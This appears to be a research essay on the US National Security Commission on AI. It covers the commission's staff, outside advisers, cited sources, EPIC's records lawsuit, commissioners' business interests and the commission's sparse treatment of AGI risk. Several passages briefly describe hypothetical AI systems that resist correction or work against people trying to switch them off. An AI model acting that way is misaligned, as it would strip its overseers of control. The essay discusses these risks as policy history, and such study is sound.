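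In 2014 Horvitz helped found AI100, a Stanford-based project that assesses the state of AI every five years. The memo that set out the project's topics included loss of control of AI systems, with the possibility that a superintelligence might act against human wishes. Horvitz told the BBC in January 2015 that he did not expect this to happen, but he thought the danger deserved study.

Later that year Horvitz and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich published a short article called *Rise of Concerns about AI*. One risk they described, the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, is that an AI system will follow an instruction too literally. For example, a self-driving car told to get to the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 miles per hour. They doubted that a runaway "intelligence explosion" was possible but allowed that systems that redesign themselves might make large jumps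 in ability.

The same fable appears in the commission's guidelines, and the extended version lists Horvitz as first author. This is good evidence that he brought an established interest in badly specified goals to the commission. He had for years treated such goals as an engineering problem to solve with testing and better design, which may also help explain why the guidelines do the same.

Before entering government, Jason Matheny worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and others studied threats to human survival. In his 2007 article *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, he argued that preventing extinction could be worth a great deal even if extinction is very unlikely, because it would end all present lives and prevent all future ones. His worked example was a system for deflecting asteroids, not AI. He later ran IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence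 services, and in 2019 founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

NSCAI's January draft cites CSET papers on private investment in AI and on automated hacking, neither of which is about AGI. CSET also published the 2021 brief on AI accidents, but only after the commission's final report. Matheny's earlier writing makes it likely that at least one commissioner took seriously the argument for reducing small risks of enormous harm, but it doesn't show that Matheny made that argument to the other 14.

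All 15 members approved the report, and its text does not show who proposed the late addition on value alignment. Horvitz knew the research, and Matheny had worked beside people who considered misaligned AI a threat to humanity, so either could have suggested it. A staff member or an outside reader of the January draft could have done so just as easily. The source of the "decades away" forecast is also uncertain. It is close to what Horvitz's 2009 panel would have expected, but it was also a common view among AI researchers.

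Whoever added the passage also had a precedent to work from, although some readers who worry about AGI welcomed the passage as one of the first calls for value alignment by a leading government. The White House had made a similar call more than four years earlier, in its October 2016 research plan for AI, which had a section on long-term safety and value alignment. The plan considered systems that might repeatedly rewrite and improve their own software, and called for research on how to confine a system during evaluation and how to check that it keeps its designers' original goals. A drafter in 2021 who had some familiarity with existing policy could have recommended alignment research without any special concern about AGI.

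## Who were the staff and advisers, and what did they bring?

The commissioners had other jobs, so a full-time staff and dozens of outside experts did much of the research and drafting. Many of the best-known outside contributors were think-tank analysts, but most of the staff were not.

### Staff, detailees and outside contributors

NSCAI's *Staff List*, which came out with the final report, names 126 people.

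| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Research and analysis staff | 29 |
| Operations and legal staff | 6 |
| Executive staff | 5 |
| Legislative affairs staff | 2 |
| Senior advisers | 2 |
| Interns | 23 |
| Outside contributors | 59 |

The first five groups make up a staff of 44. The list omits their previous employers but gives military ranks for three of the researchers: an Army lieutenant colonel, a Navy captain and an Air Force colonel. These three were presumably detailees, officers or civil servants whom a home agency lends to another body. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Yll Bajraktari thanked agencies for lending "both civilian and military personnel" but didn't say how many. The list doesn't identify civilian detailees, so three is a minimum.

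Some of the other careers are easy to trace. Michael Garris had been a computer scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rama Elluru a judge at the patent office, and Charles Howell a scientist at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. Seth Center, a senior adviser, had worked at the White House and then at the think tank CSIS. Of these four, Bajraktari and the three officers, only Center came from a think tank. Eight people out of 44 is a small and uneven sample, but it suggests that the staff came mainly from government.

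The outside contributors were more mixed and included patent specialists such as Paul Michel, a retired appeals judge, and Adam Mossoff, a law professor. The table gives the positions of twelve contributors who worked on security or technology. Seven of these positions come from NSCAI's *Working Group Agendas* (2020), the May release of its *Working Group Materials* (2020) and CNAS's *AI Task Force Press Briefing*.

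| Contributor | Position around the time of the commission |
|---|---|
| Jack Shanahan | Air Force general and head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center |
| Dean Souleles | Chief technology adviser to the intelligence agencies' central office |
| John Beieler | Director of science and technology at the same office |
| Raj Shah | Co-founder of the company Arceo.AI, formerly head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit |
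| Brendan McCord | President of the company Tulco Labs |
| Nadia Schadlow | Former deputy national security adviser, then at the Hudson Institute |
| Paul Scharre | Director of the technology program at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) |
| Elsa Kania | Adjunct fellow at CNAS |
| Michael Horowitz | Professor at the University of Pennsylvania and adjunct fellow at CNAS |
| Andrew Imbrie | Senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) |
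| John Bansemer | Retired Air Force general and senior fellow at CSET |
| Jeffrey Ding | Researcher on Chinese AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute |

Seven of the twelve had a post at a policy institute. The share among all 59 is probably lower, because think-tank analysts publish under their own names and are easier to trace than engineers or officials.

Some of the outside contributors also had leading roles. The agenda for the May 2019 meeting of the working group on international cooperation and competitiveness listed Scharre and Schadlow as the group's "Expert Leads", and they were due to open the meeting with Bajraktari. By June, a member of the commission's staff had the equivalent title.

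### What Bajraktari had done before

Bajraktari joined the Pentagon in 2010 and worked on policy toward Afghanistan and India. He was later a special assistant to General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and an aide to Robert Work, who was then Deputy Secretary of Defense and later became the commission's vice chair. In the Trump administration he became chief of staff to H. R. McMaster, the national security adviser.

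This history helps explain the commission's emphasis on China. McMaster's staff produced the 2017 National Security Strategy, which said that competition between great powers had returned and named China and Russia as the main challengers. Schadlow was its lead author, and Center worked on it. At the Pentagon, Work had promoted the "Third Offset", a plan to use autonomy and other new technology to make up for rivals' growing military strength. According to the June release of NSCAI's *Working Group Materials* (2020), he was due to brief fellow commissioners on it in September 2019.

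Competition with China was official American policy before the commission existed, and several of the people running the commission had helped write that policy, so they didn't need a think tank to suggest it. An equally experienced team from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, might have started with accidents and asked about rivals later.

### Who drafted, and who approved

The commission's staff prepared much of what the commissioners read and some of what they said. The April edition of NSCAI's *Vaughn Index* (2020), a list of documents that the commission withheld or censored, describes staff-written draft agendas, research memos and meeting summaries. It also lists two sets of talking points, one for commissioners' public remarks and a ten-page set for their conversations with members of Congress. After the China meeting in May 2019, the staff had three days to prepare a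 framework for the working group. Commissioners would then present the framework to the full commission.

The commissioners could stop or redirect this work. For the group on education and the workforce, the staff chose and invited the experts, but commissioner José-Marie Griffiths, who led the group, had to approve each one beforehand. A September 2019 agenda set aside time for commissioners to settle the group's "statements of belief" and a draft list of recommendations. In June 2019 the staff wrote a research note, apparently on whether to revive Congress's old Office of Technology Assessment, but the commission decided not to take up the issue.

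This arrangement gave the staff most of their influence at the start, when they decided which questions deserved a memo. A commissioner can easily correct a bad paragraph about export controls, but is less likely to notice that nobody has written a memo about AGI. The withheld documents might include such a memo, but the visible titles are about subjects such as deepfakes, definitions of AI and the workforce.

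Think tanks also shared work with the commission before publishing it. The July edition of NSCAI's *Vaughn Index* (2020) records that the commission held a 50-page draft, dated September 2019, of the CNAS report *The American AI Century*. CNAS published the report that December with the subtitle *A Blueprint for Action*, which is close to the name the commission later gave its own detailed plans. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since many policy plans in Washington are called blueprints.

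The commission expected help in return. The workforce group's "campaign plan" set aside the last quarter of 2020 for building support, including an awareness campaign and "articles from academia, think tanks, and commissioners." An analyst who had contributed to a recommendation might later argue for it in print as an independent voice. The plan shows that the staff saw think tanks partly as allies in getting recommendations adopted, though it doesn't show that anyone wrote such an article.

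### Which briefings the commissioners heard

EPIC, the civil liberties group that sued for the commission's records, counted more than 100 briefings in the first year, all closed to the public. Bajraktari wrote that the commission met "anyone who thinks about AI" and was willing to make time. The agendas suggest a narrower range of subjects than that implies.

Eight of the agendas that EPIC obtained, for working group meetings between April and September 2019, list 37 sessions with speakers. About 20 had only American officials or officers as speakers, and another five had only foreign diplomats. The first meeting on security applications consisted of classified briefings on intelligence, defense strategy, the Pentagon's AI projects and DARPA's research program. None of the session titles mentions accidents, alignment or general AI, but the commission blacked out most of the discussion questions,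 so the agendas don't rule out that speakers raised these subjects.

The commission invited one of the world's best-known experts on AGI risk, Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. He is on the agenda for a 90-minute session that a group on partnerships with business held in Santa Clara, California, on 7 May 2019. The agenda also lists someone from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity whose movement includes many people worried about AGI, and Trae Stephens, chairman of the weapons company Anduril.

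Their session was called "How should DoD improve cooperation on AI?" The organizers asked how the Pentagon could work with companies and nonprofits to improve citizens' well-being, and what made cooperation difficult. The questions were sensible, but Russell was an odd person to ask. He had spent years arguing that a machine with a fixed, slightly wrong objective would resist correction, and the agenda had no obvious place for that argument.

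The agenda lists Mignon Clyburn, Steve Chien and a stand-in for Andy Jassy of Amazon as being in the room with Russell. Jason Matheny had worked on threats to human survival and was the commissioner best prepared to ask Russell about loss of control. But he was across the country at the Pentagon that day, leading the meeting about China, probably because of a scheduling accident.

The commission's reading was more varied than its briefings. NSCAI's *Outside Reports Resources* (2020) includes the *China AI Development Report 2018*, by Tsinghua University and several partners. The report ranked China first in the number of AI papers but found that the country had only 977 top-tier AI specialists, about a fifth of the American total. It also described a survey in which the Chinese public's worries included "social crises that might be caused if AI is out of control". The staff therefore had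 evidence that China was weaker than it looked and that ordinary Chinese people had a fear the commission hardly discussed.

In his letter, Bajraktari wrote that nearly all of the commission's partners agreed that AI was enormously powerful, that investment was urgent and that democratic principles should guide AI's use. He added that the commission had heard concerns that AI, "like any technology", could create new problems. People who worry about AGI mostly reject that comparison, because no earlier tool could work against the people trying to switch it off. If they made that point to the commission, Bajraktari did not include it in his summary.

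### What the footnotes cite

Footnotes are another indication of whose work influenced the text. The sample is 58 notes, made up of the first 13 in the introduction to the January draft and all those in the web editions of chapters 1 (new threats), 4 (autonomous weapons) and 7 (justified confidence). Each outside work counts once per chapter. Notes that only comment, or that refer to the commission's own work, don't count. Works are categorized by publisher, except for testimony, which is categorized by the witness's employer. The United Nations counts as government, and CSET as a think tank although it is part of Georgetown University. "AI safety" means work on alignment, loss of control or AGI.

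| Type of source | Introduction | Chapter 1 | Chapter 4 | Chapter 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 2 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 13 |
| Universities, journals and research papers | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Companies and technical bodies | 3 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Think tanks | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| News media | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Popular books | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
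| Total | 18 | 36 | 4 | 1 | 59 |

Think tanks supplied about one in six citations, fewer than government or academic research. In NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, the chapter with the most notes, many of the academic works cited are technical papers on hacking or machine learning. The four outside works cited in NSCAI's summary of chapter 4 come from the UN, the Pentagon and the State Department, and the only one cited in its summary of chapter 7 is an engineering standard.

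The count of zero works on AI safety depends partly on the definition, because seven works in the sample deal with attacks on AI systems or with testing them, which some researchers would call safety. The web editions are also summaries, and a stray note number, 29, in the eight-note summary of chapter 4 suggests that the full chapter has many more notes. The extended version of the commission's guidelines on responsible AI does cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The sample supports only the conclusion that the commissioners didn't rely on research about AGI when they introduced their argument or described the main threats.

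Counting works by publisher also understates the think tanks' influence. In the introduction, NSCAI cites Horowitz once, Kania twice and a CSET paper on automated hacking that Bansemer co-wrote, so outside contributors wrote or co-wrote four of the 18 works. Horowitz's article counts as academic because it appeared in a university journal. Matt Chessen's paper on propaganda counts as a think-tank work in chapter 1, but he was a State Department adviser and was due to brief commissioners in June 2019.

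Chapter 4 is a clearer example. The table lists no think tanks for that chapter, but its idea of an incidents agreement for autonomous military systems also appears in *AI and International Stability*, a CNAS paper that Horowitz and Scharre published in January 2021. This is good evidence that outside contributors shaped the report, in this case by making it pay more attention to accidents.

### Contributors who doubted the race

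Several contributors had publicly disagreed with parts of what the commission later said. The preparatory reading for the May 2019 meeting on China included Scharre's *Killer Apps*, a new article in *Foreign Affairs*. Scharre argued that the main danger of an AI arms race was that countries that believed they were racing would rush out unsafe systems, rather than that the United States would lose. His 2018 book on autonomous weapons, *Army of None*, also has a chapter on fears of superintelligent machines.

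Kania had written that the pursuit of AI was "more than an arms race", because most of the technology has civilian uses. She and Imbrie wrote a 2019 CSET paper on how the United States could work with China and Russia on AI safety. Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) scored China's overall AI capacity at about half the American level. Heather Roff, another contributor, argued in a 2019 article that the arms-race comparison was a mistake. Staff exchanged emails in May 2019 about her speech at Purdue University, according to the February edition of NSCAI's *Vaughn Index* (2020).

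These doubts had some effect. The commissioners proposed talks with Beijing, said that AI was unlike the race to the moon and warned that competition could push states to use untested weapons. But these warnings appear mostly in the chapter on weapons, while the argument for urgency appears throughout the report. Outside experts can improve a chapter they help with and still have little say over the introduction.

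Most of the doubters were also worried about something other than AGI. The unsafe systems Scharre described were mainly military software that might fail in combat, and Ding was correcting exaggerated claims about China. If the commission had accepted everything they wrote, it would have produced a calmer report with more about accidents, but not necessarily more about loss of control.

Matheny is the best evidence that the commission had people who knew about AGI risk. A draft biography in NSCAI's *Organizational Documents* (2020) mentions his work at Oxford and his role as co-chair of the task force that wrote the White House's 2016 research plan for AI. He had therefore helped produce a federal call for alignment research before the commission added one to its final report. That makes him a more likely source of the addition than most of his colleagues, though no document shows that he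 proposed it.

Matheny's think tank, CSET, started in 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that regards advanced AI as a possible threat to humanity. Open Philanthropy also paid CNAS, another think tank, to support Richard Danzig's work on technological risk. CNAS takes money from defense contractors and technology companies as well, so its donors wanted quite different things from AI policy.

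The worries of the philanthropists who made these grants had little effect on the final report, even if, as a suspicious reader could argue, the grants gave them a way into the commission. Much of CSET's early research was on chips, talent and China, subjects that officials were already asking about. The four citations of CSET publications in the footnote sample are all to work on hacking or the security of AI systems.

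## How far did industry members shape the agenda?

Five of the 15 commissioners worked for or had large investments in companies that sold, or hoped to sell, AI or cloud computing to the government. The commission's advice on spending and purchasing suited those companies. It is much harder to show that these interests kept AGI risk out of the final report.

### The commissioners and their employers

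The table combines the posts that EPIC listed for December 2019 with the working groups in a July 2019 status update, an internal email that EPIC (2021) obtained. Two entries come from other sources. The Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, lists Schmidt's job at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Responsible Statecraft (2022) reported that Work chaired the board of SparkCognition Government Systems, an AI company serving national security agencies.

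| Commissioner | Post | Working group | Business with the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Technical adviser to Alphabet until 2020 | Research | Alphabet shares and AI start-ups |
| Andrew Moore | Head of Google Cloud AI | Research | Cloud and AI |
| Eric Horvitz | Director of Microsoft Research Labs | Research | Cloud and AI |
| Safra Catz | Chief executive of Oracle | Security applications | Cloud and databases |
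| Andy Jassy | Chief executive of Amazon Web Services | Security applications | Cloud and AI |
| Katharina McFarland | Consultant at Cypress International, former Pentagon official | Security applications | Defense consulting |
| Ken Ford | Chief executive of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Security applications | Contract research |
| Steve Chien | Head of an AI group at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Security applications | None evident |
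| Gilman Louie | Partner at the venture capital firm Alsop Louie | International competitiveness | Technology investments |
| Chris Darby | Chief executive of In-Q-Tel | International competitiveness | Invests in start-ups for intelligence agencies |
| Jason Matheny | Director of CSET | International competitiveness | None evident |
| Robert Work (vice chair) | Former Deputy Secretary of Defense | Workforce | Chairman of a defense AI company by 2022 |
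| José-Marie Griffiths | President of Dakota State University | Workforce | None evident |
| William Mark | Division director at SRI International, a research institute | Workforce | Contract research |
| Mignon Clyburn | Open Society fellow, former communications regulator | Workforce | None evident |

The five members with the clearest stake are Schmidt, Moore, Horvitz, Catz and Jassy. Tech Brew (2020) noted that Microsoft and Amazon had large cloud contracts with defense and intelligence agencies. Google was more hesitant, and pulled out of a Pentagon project on drone footage after thousands of its employees protested in 2018. But *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an EPIC analysis, still counted Google with Oracle and Amazon among the companies that regularly compete for defense contracts.

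These companies were also rivals. During the commission's first year, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle fought over a Pentagon cloud contract called JEDI, worth up to $10 billion. Each wanted to win it, but all of them wanted the government to buy more. If they biased the commission's advice, they probably biased it toward generous spending and quick purchasing, not toward one firm.

The five could not make a substantive decision alone, because it needed the votes of eight of the 15 members. But all three members of the research group, where a discussion of AGI would most naturally have started, were among the five. Alphabet owned DeepMind, a laboratory that aimed to build AGI, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which had the same aim, in July 2019. So all three had ties to a company with money in AGI. One of them, Horvitz, had also been studying the long-term dangers of AI for a decade.

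The staff wrote the group's first agenda. Emails that EPIC (2020) released show them clearing a draft with Moore before they sent it to Schmidt and Horvitz. According to EPIC (2020), which also published Horvitz's copy, the two-hour meeting in May 2019 would cover three subjects:

- a comparison of AI research in the United States, China and Europe;
- a 20-year research plan by academic computer scientists;
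- a private company's analysis of what the Pentagon spent on AI research.

When the staff asked for feedback on the agenda, Horvitz replied "Thanks!" about two minutes later. This suggests that the group started with a comparison between countries because the staff proposed one and nobody objected, though it doesn't prove that Horvitz was happy with the agenda.

### What EPIC sued for

EPIC wanted the commission's records, advance notice of its meetings and the right to attend them. It sent a request to the Pentagon in February 2019 and another to the commission that September, and sued 16 days later. EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) relied mainly on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records that already exist. The Federal Advisory Committee Act makes advisory bodies announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish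 their papers without waiting for a request.

In October 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden refused EPIC's request for an emergency order. The government then argued that the commission was not an "agency" and so didn't have to release records. McFadden rejected this on 3 December, because the law's definition of an agency includes establishments in the executive branch, and Congress had made the commission one. EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019) quotes his complaint that the government, "like a stranger offering candy to a child", had invited the court not to read the law literally.

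The government then used this defeat to argue that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) rejected that argument on 1 June. McFadden compared the commission to Janus, the two-faced Roman god, because one law covers its past records and the other its future meetings. Levine (2020), in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, explained that the ruling also drew on the act that created the commission. Congress had exempted other bodies from the open-meetings law in that act, so it evidently knew how to exempt the commission and had chosen not to. The two sides settled in July 2021 (EPIC, 2021).

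In the preface to its final report, NSCAI named transparency as one of the two principles that had guided its work. It said it had posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment and answered more than two dozen requests for records. It also wrote that it had held its public meetings "As a Federal Advisory Committee", although government lawyers had spent months arguing in court that it was not one.

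Schmidt does not seem to have insisted on secrecy. In July 2019, two months before the lawsuit, he told Bajraktari that he wanted more public meetings even though he thought the law didn't require them, and Bajraktari agreed. But the commission held at least five full meetings in private before the June 2020 ruling. By then it had adopted its seven principles and published its first set of recommendations, so the public could watch only after the commissioners had chosen their program and were filling in the details.

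### What the papers revealed

One of the released papers, a report on Chinese surveillance, has embarrassed the commission. It called the consequences "draconian", but also called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI and streets full of cameras "good infrastructure for smart cities". In the technology business, a killer application is a use so attractive that it sells the underlying product, so the phrase may have been meant to explain why Chinese AI companies grew, not to praise surveillance. The commission's final report condemned the practice.

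It isn't clear who wrote the report. EPIC calls it internal, while Winters wrote that a presentation framing American policy as direct competition with China came from an outside group. These may be two different documents, but if they are the same one, the staff were passing on the outside group's argument.

An email exchange about a footnote in the commission's 2019 interim report is a better clue to commercial influence. The footnote sharply criticized the European Union's main privacy law, which Google, Amazon and Microsoft had to obey. But the commission blacked out the names on the emails, so the messages could have come from a technology executive or from a staff member with no stake in the law.

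Schmidt's emails are more informative, because his name is on them. On 2 August 2019 Bajraktari sent all the commissioners a staff draft of a "beliefs document", meant as the foundation for the interim report. Schmidt replied the next day, in an email that EPIC (2021) later released. He suggested adding material on:

- generative AI, and how states and terrorists might use it;
- the country's dependence on Taiwan for chips;
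- specialized chips for AI;
- new algorithms that might make AI less fragile and less expensive;
- quantum computers as a way to train AI.

He also asked the staff to point out that synthetic data could change the balance of data between countries, and that the United States gained far more than it lost from foreign students. Because of AI's reliability problems, he wanted them to state every time that people would have to supervise these systems. He didn't mention AGI.

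The interim report published that November matches his advice on synthetic data and foreign talent, though other readers of the draft may have made the same suggestions. Technology companies benefit from foreign graduates, but the point about synthetic data weakened the case for alarm about China, which someone seeking contracts would have wanted to strengthen.

Schmidt could also get the staff to study a subject by asking about it. That summer he asked how AI would affect deterrence, and what the United States should do if China annexed Taiwan and the supply of the fastest chips fell to zero. By 16 July the staff had given him a paper on each question and invited him to send more. Both subjects became important in the final report. If he had asked for a paper on AGI, he would almost certainly have received one.

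### Schmidt's investments

In October 2022, CNBC and the news site Protocol reported on Schmidt's AI investments during his time as chairman. Two months later, Senator Warren (2022) summarized their findings in a letter to the Secretary of Defense. Schmidt and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into AI companies. His venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for contracts worth up to $950 million, and Duality Technologies, which won contracts from DARPA while Schmidt was chairman. He had personally invested in Beacon, a freight company that uses AI. Winters also lists investments in the AI company Abacus.AI and the data firm Civis Analytics, and a 20% stake in the hedge fund D. E. Shaw.

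Schmidt told the government about Beacon, but the public did not learn of the connection until 2022. The commission withheld his entire financial disclosure form. It ran to 38 pages, while such forms are usually about a dozen, according to EPIC (2021).

Warren wrote that members of federal advisory committees count as special government employees, who serve part-time and can keep their outside jobs. They must not take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that affects their own finances. Breaking this rule can lead to five years in prison or a civil penalty of up to $110,107.

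A contract for Rebellion Defense is clearly a "particular matter", so Schmidt could not have advised on it. But federal ethics regulations don't count broad policy that affects a large and diverse group as a particular matter, and a proposal to multiply national spending on AI research is arguably such a policy. A chairman could therefore follow the rules, disclose everything and still recommend policies that would make him richer.

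Warren thought Schmidt had "a clear conflict of interest", but didn't accuse him of a crime. She asked the Pentagon ten questions, including whether Schmidt had received any waivers and whether anyone had told him to sell investments or step back from decisions. Schmidt's spokesperson told CNBC that he had followed all the rules.

*Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry*, a later investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, found that in 2019 a foundation controlled by Schmidt and his wife put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI holdings. The commission's final report called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" when it described the challenge facing the West. One of Schmidt's organizations declined to comment and another didn't respond.

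The investigators also found that in September 2019 an employee of Schmidt's private venture, Schmidt Futures, asked the commission's staff to suggest people Schmidt could meet "in a personal capacity" in China. A research director replied that the staff would be happy to help. Government employees may not use official time to run a superior's private errands, so this is arguably a clearer ethical problem than the investments, though it is a small one and has little bearing on the commission's advice. According to a Chinese university's summary, Schmidt said on the trip that the United States should treat China as a competitor and not an enemy.

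### Matching the advice to the interests

According to FedScoop, Robert Work summarized the final report as four priorities: leadership, talent, hardware and investment. A large technology company could profit from all four, so it is easy to find recommendations that match the industry members' interests. Recommendations that would cost these companies money are therefore at least as informative about the members' influence.

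| Recommendation | Effect on the companies and investors | Another reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for civilian AI research | More customers for cloud computing, chips and start-ups | Companies underfund research that doesn't pay off quickly |
| Faster adoption of AI by the Pentagon | More contracts | Work had promoted this at the Pentagon years earlier |
| New chip factories | A safer supply, and gains for chip investors | China could cut off Taiwan's exports |
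| Easier immigration for AI graduates | More people to hire | Universities and laboratories need them too |
| No binding limits on the use of AI | Fewer restrictions on products | Members may have thought limits premature |
| Risk assessments and an independent auditor for government AI | Extra work for suppliers | Protects civil liberties |
| A digital academy and reserve corps | Less need for contractors | Agencies lack technical staff |
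| Tighter export controls and more disclosure by investors | Lost sales, and possible losses on Chinese holdings | Slows China's military |

Schmidt was not alone in wanting much more money for research. Fortune (2020) reported that the White House already planned to spend $2 billion a year on non-military AI research by 2022, the same figure at which the commission's own plan started. CNAS was urging $25 billion a year by 2025. CNAS is not fully independent, because it has technology donors, but the government's plan shows that the commissioners wanted to multiply spending under an existing policy rather than create a new one.

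The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* found that Schmidt and his associates played a major part in shaping the later law that subsidized American chip factories, and that his network of investments could benefit from it. His emails show that he was worried about Taiwan in 2019, and the danger was real, so he may have sincerely supported a policy that was also profitable.

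The lack of binding limits is the part of the agenda that best fits commercial interests. The commission recommended several checks on the government's own AI, including a task force to propose legal restrictions. But EPIC had asked for "express, binding limits" straight away, and accused the commissioners of planning to "kick the can down the road". Schmidt's later remarks suggest that he disliked such limits on principle. In December 2021 he asked, "Why don't we wait until something bad happens" before working out how to regulate AI. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2023), he said he would prefer an agreement among the leading companies. Waiting for harm before regulating is a terrible policy for a system that people might never regain control of, even if it is tolerable for a faulty hiring program.

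### Does money explain the gap on AGI?

One argument is that industry members limited what the commission said about AGI. Alphabet and Microsoft had invested in laboratories that wanted to build AGI. If a federal commission had called AGI dangerous, Congress might have started to inspect or license those laboratories. Commissioners with ties to the two companies therefore had a reason to say little about it. The published text is at least consistent with this argument, since the commissioners asked for research on value alignment, which costs the companies nothing, and proposed no duties for AGI developers.

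However, the same interests could easily have led the commissioners to warn that China might build AGI first, which would have been an excellent way to get public money for American laboratories. Instead, they wrote in the January draft that AGI was decades away. Commercial interest could explain either silence or alarm, so it doesn't explain much about the commission's choice. Congress was also not seriously considering a licensing system for AGI in 2020, so the companies had little regulation to oppose.

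People without a financial stake in AI didn't say much more about the risks of general AI than industry members did. EPIC, which sold no AI and distrusted the commission enough to sue it, worried mainly about privacy, bias, human rights and autonomous weapons. The Stanford panel of 2021 also thought that fully general AI was far off. Even the three organizations that study catastrophic risks gave AGI only one sentence in their comment to the commission. Griffiths, Chien and the other commissioners with no evident business interest approved the same text as Schmidt and Jassy.

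The members' belief that AGI was remote explains the short passage more simply, as does a mandate that put competitiveness first and left AGI to the commissioners' discretion. The desire for consensus probably contributed too. Eight votes were enough, but Bajraktari hoped that even a routine status report in July 2019 would pass unanimously. A group that wants unanimity tends to reduce a divisive subject to sentences that nobody minds, and the passage on AGI, which describes two schools of thought and sides with neither, reads a bit like that. But the commissioners agreed on autonomous weapons, which were far more controversial in public, so the desire for consensus can't be the whole explanation.

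These causes are hard to separate completely, because people find it easier to believe that a technology's dangers are remote when their employer is investing in it. Still, commercial interest probably did more to limit what the commissioners recommended about AGI risk than to keep the subject out of the report. They asked only for research, though they could have asked companies to report dangerous experiments or to let the government test their most capable systems.

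Records that could help settle this question already exist. The commission wrote a summary of the research group's second meeting, held at the Pentagon in June 2019, but blacked it out. The other commissioners' comments on the beliefs document were due by 1 September that year. Someone presumably also has the versions of the AGI passage written between January and March 2021, with the names of those who changed it.

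These papers might show that Horvitz or Matheny proposed a stronger warning and a colleague objected. If the objection was that it would invite regulation, the commercial explanation would be much more plausible. An objection that AGI was too distant would suggest that timelines were the reason, and an objection that Congress hadn't asked about AGI would suggest that the mandate was. The papers might also show that nobody proposed a stronger warning, in which case the companies had nothing to suppress.

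The members' later behavior is also evidence. After the commission closed, Schmidt still had large AI investments, and AGI came to seem much nearer. If he had kept quiet about AGI's dangers because of money, he still had that reason to stay quiet, but if he had done so because he thought AGI was decades away, he should have begun to talk about them.

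## What did the commission's leaders and staff say about AGI after 2021?

Schmidt began to warn about AGI in 2023, once it seemed near. The think tank he founded to continue the commission's work took up his warnings only to a limited extent. Its staff wrote about AGI mainly as the next technology in which the United States had to beat China.

### A private successor

The commission closed on 1 October 2021, and four days later Schmidt launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). According to SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), Schmidt would lead it and Bajraktari would be chief executive. The board included Work and Nadia Schadlow, who had contributed to the commission from outside. Much of the commission's staff also joined SCSP, including its chief of staff and its director of operations.

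AI Today (2025), a promotional magazine, attributes the idea partly to Henry Kissinger. In the 1950s Kissinger had led a project for Nelson Rockefeller that brought experts together to plan American Cold War strategy, and he thought the country was at "a similar historical moment". Schmidt said chairing the commission had helped convince him that the United States had to "think, organize and compete in significantly new ways". Neither man mentioned AGI in the announcement.

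SCSP describes itself as a private foundation and a subsidiary of another foundation, the Schmidt Innovation Fund. The disclosure laws that EPIC had used against the commission don't apply to private foundations, so outsiders know less about how SCSP's staff reached their conclusions. But the staff no longer needed 15 commissioners to agree on a text. Their writing about AGI at SCSP is therefore better evidence of their own views than the commission's final report.

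Schmidt was already willing to discuss the control of AGI in other settings. In November 2021 he published *The Age of AI* with Kissinger and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. They expected that only a few rich organizations could afford to build AGI, thought that society would have to restrict its uses, and asked who would control it. These are good questions that could have been asked before March 2021, but they are mostly about which people would control an AGI that obeys them. A month after the book came out, Schmidt still wanted to wait for something bad to happen before regulating AI.

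In a 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Schmidt wrote that rivals "should explore limits on AI capabilities" even as they compete. He wanted the United States to separate its AI industry from China's in some areas and keep working with China in others, which was close to the commission's position. SCSP's first report came out that September, eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Schmidt and Work presented the report to journalists as a plan for long-term competitiveness (George Washington University, *Dr. Eric Schmidt, chair of the Board of Advisors, and Robert Work*, 2022).

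### The warnings of 2023

In May 2023 Schmidt told a conference in London that AI posed an existential risk, meaning that it could harm or kill a great many people. His examples were systems that find unknown flaws in software or discover dangerous biology. In November he told an audience in Washington that the danger would come when computers started to make their own decisions, perhaps within two to four years. He said that governments took 18 years after Hiroshima to agree on a nuclear test ban, and that there was no time for such a delay with AI. He wanted an international panel of experts, like the one that assesses climate science.

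He still had his investments, but his expectations about when AGI would arrive had changed a lot. That fits the idea that he said little about AGI in 2021 because he thought it was remote. It doesn't entirely rule out a commercial motive, because an expert panel would not harm an AI investor's interests, and that same May he favored an agreement among the leading companies over regulation.

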